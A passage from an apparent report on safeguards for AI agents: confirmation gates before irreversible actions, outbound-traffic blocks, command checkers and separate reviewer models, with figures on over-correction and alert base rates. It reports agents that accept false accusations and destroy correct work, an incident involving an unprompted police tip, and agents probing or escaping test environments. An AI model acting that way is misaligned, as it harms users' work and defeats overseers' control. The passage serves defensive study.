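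This version still requires the tasks to be exchangeable, though not the steps. Suppose a company sets its threshold using past cases from an agent that handles small refunds. The agent does well, so staff start sending it disputed refunds. Or the agent reorganises the customer records, and every later task starts from the new layout. In both cases the agent's own work has changed the mix of tasks, so the old threshold no longer carries a guarantee. The company needs to notice the change and collect new labelled cases.

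### Confirmation before irreversible actions

A developer can also require confirmation for certain kinds of action, however confident the agent is. This assumes that the harness can recognise those actions and that whoever confirms them pays attention.

*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested agents whose users falsely accused them of mistakes. The agents often accepted the accusation and damaged correct work. The paper tested two safeguards against this. One was a gate that held back deletions, rollbacks and similar commands until the agent cited evidence from its workspace or the user confirmed a second time. The other was a written rule that required new evidence before the agent reversed verified work. The figures combine results from GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3.

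| Safeguard | Over-correction |
|---|---|
| None | 41.9% |
| Written rule | 13.2% |
| Gate on irreversible actions | 11.9% |

The gate cut over-correction by about 72%, but agents with the gate falsely admitted to mistakes more often than agents with the written rule. The gate often kept them from acting on those admissions, so a developer can prevent much of the damage without first fixing the agent's judgment.

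How often the agent interrupts the user depends on how many actions count as irreversible. If a 300-step job contains three, the user answers at most three questions, compared with 300 if every step needs approval. The risk is that the list of irreversible actions leaves one out. A rule that required approval only for purchases and deletions would have allowed the police tip.

### Limits enforced by software

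Software can block an action outright, regardless of how the agent evaluates it. This works if the limits are set correctly and cover every route to the same result. Anthropic's July incidents began when a misconfigured test environment left internet access open. Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence and needed several. Its computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default.

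Fixed checks can also catch invalid actions before they run. Althoubi measured this in the 2026 paper *Look Before You Leap*, which shares its main title with the exploration experiment described earlier. A program checked 9,930 shell commands for 482 tools. It caught 95.8% of invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of valid ones. All the false alarms came from the check on command options, because the help texts it relied on were incomplete. The checks on syntax and on whether the called program exists caught half of the errors.

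The full check would produce about 20 false alarms for an agent that runs 200 valid commands. Sending them back to the agent takes some computation, but sending them to a person would make the tool tiresome to use. The check also tests only whether a command is valid, so it would pass a correctly written command that deletes the wrong folder.

The format of an action can matter as much as checking it. When the text in files had shifted by one line, edits that located text by line number corrupted 99.1% of the files without an error message. Edits that quoted the text to be replaced failed visibly instead, which gives the agent a chance to stop and look again.

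### Review by a separate model

Rules can't cover every harmful action, so some developers have a second model review actions before they run. The reviewer needs information about what the user allowed, and it helps only to the extent that it doesn't make the same mistakes as the agent. Anthropic now uses a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment. When it finds one, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person.

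Rare violations make such alerts hard to handle. Suppose an agent breaks a restriction in one action out of 10,000, and a reviewer catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary actions. Over a million actions:

| | Actions | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 100 | 95 |
| Ordinary actions | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Fewer than one in 100 of the reviewer's alerts identifies a real violation. If every alert ended the task, the reviewer would stop about 105 legitimate actions for each violation it caught. Lowering the false alarm rate to 0.01% would make nearly half the alerts correct, which would improve the system far more than catching the five violations it still misses.

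People who see mostly false alarms may start to dismiss real ones. In a related task, Anthropic used automated monitors to help review its training environments. The monitors flagged flawed environments, but human reviewers sometimes marked the flags as false positives, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.
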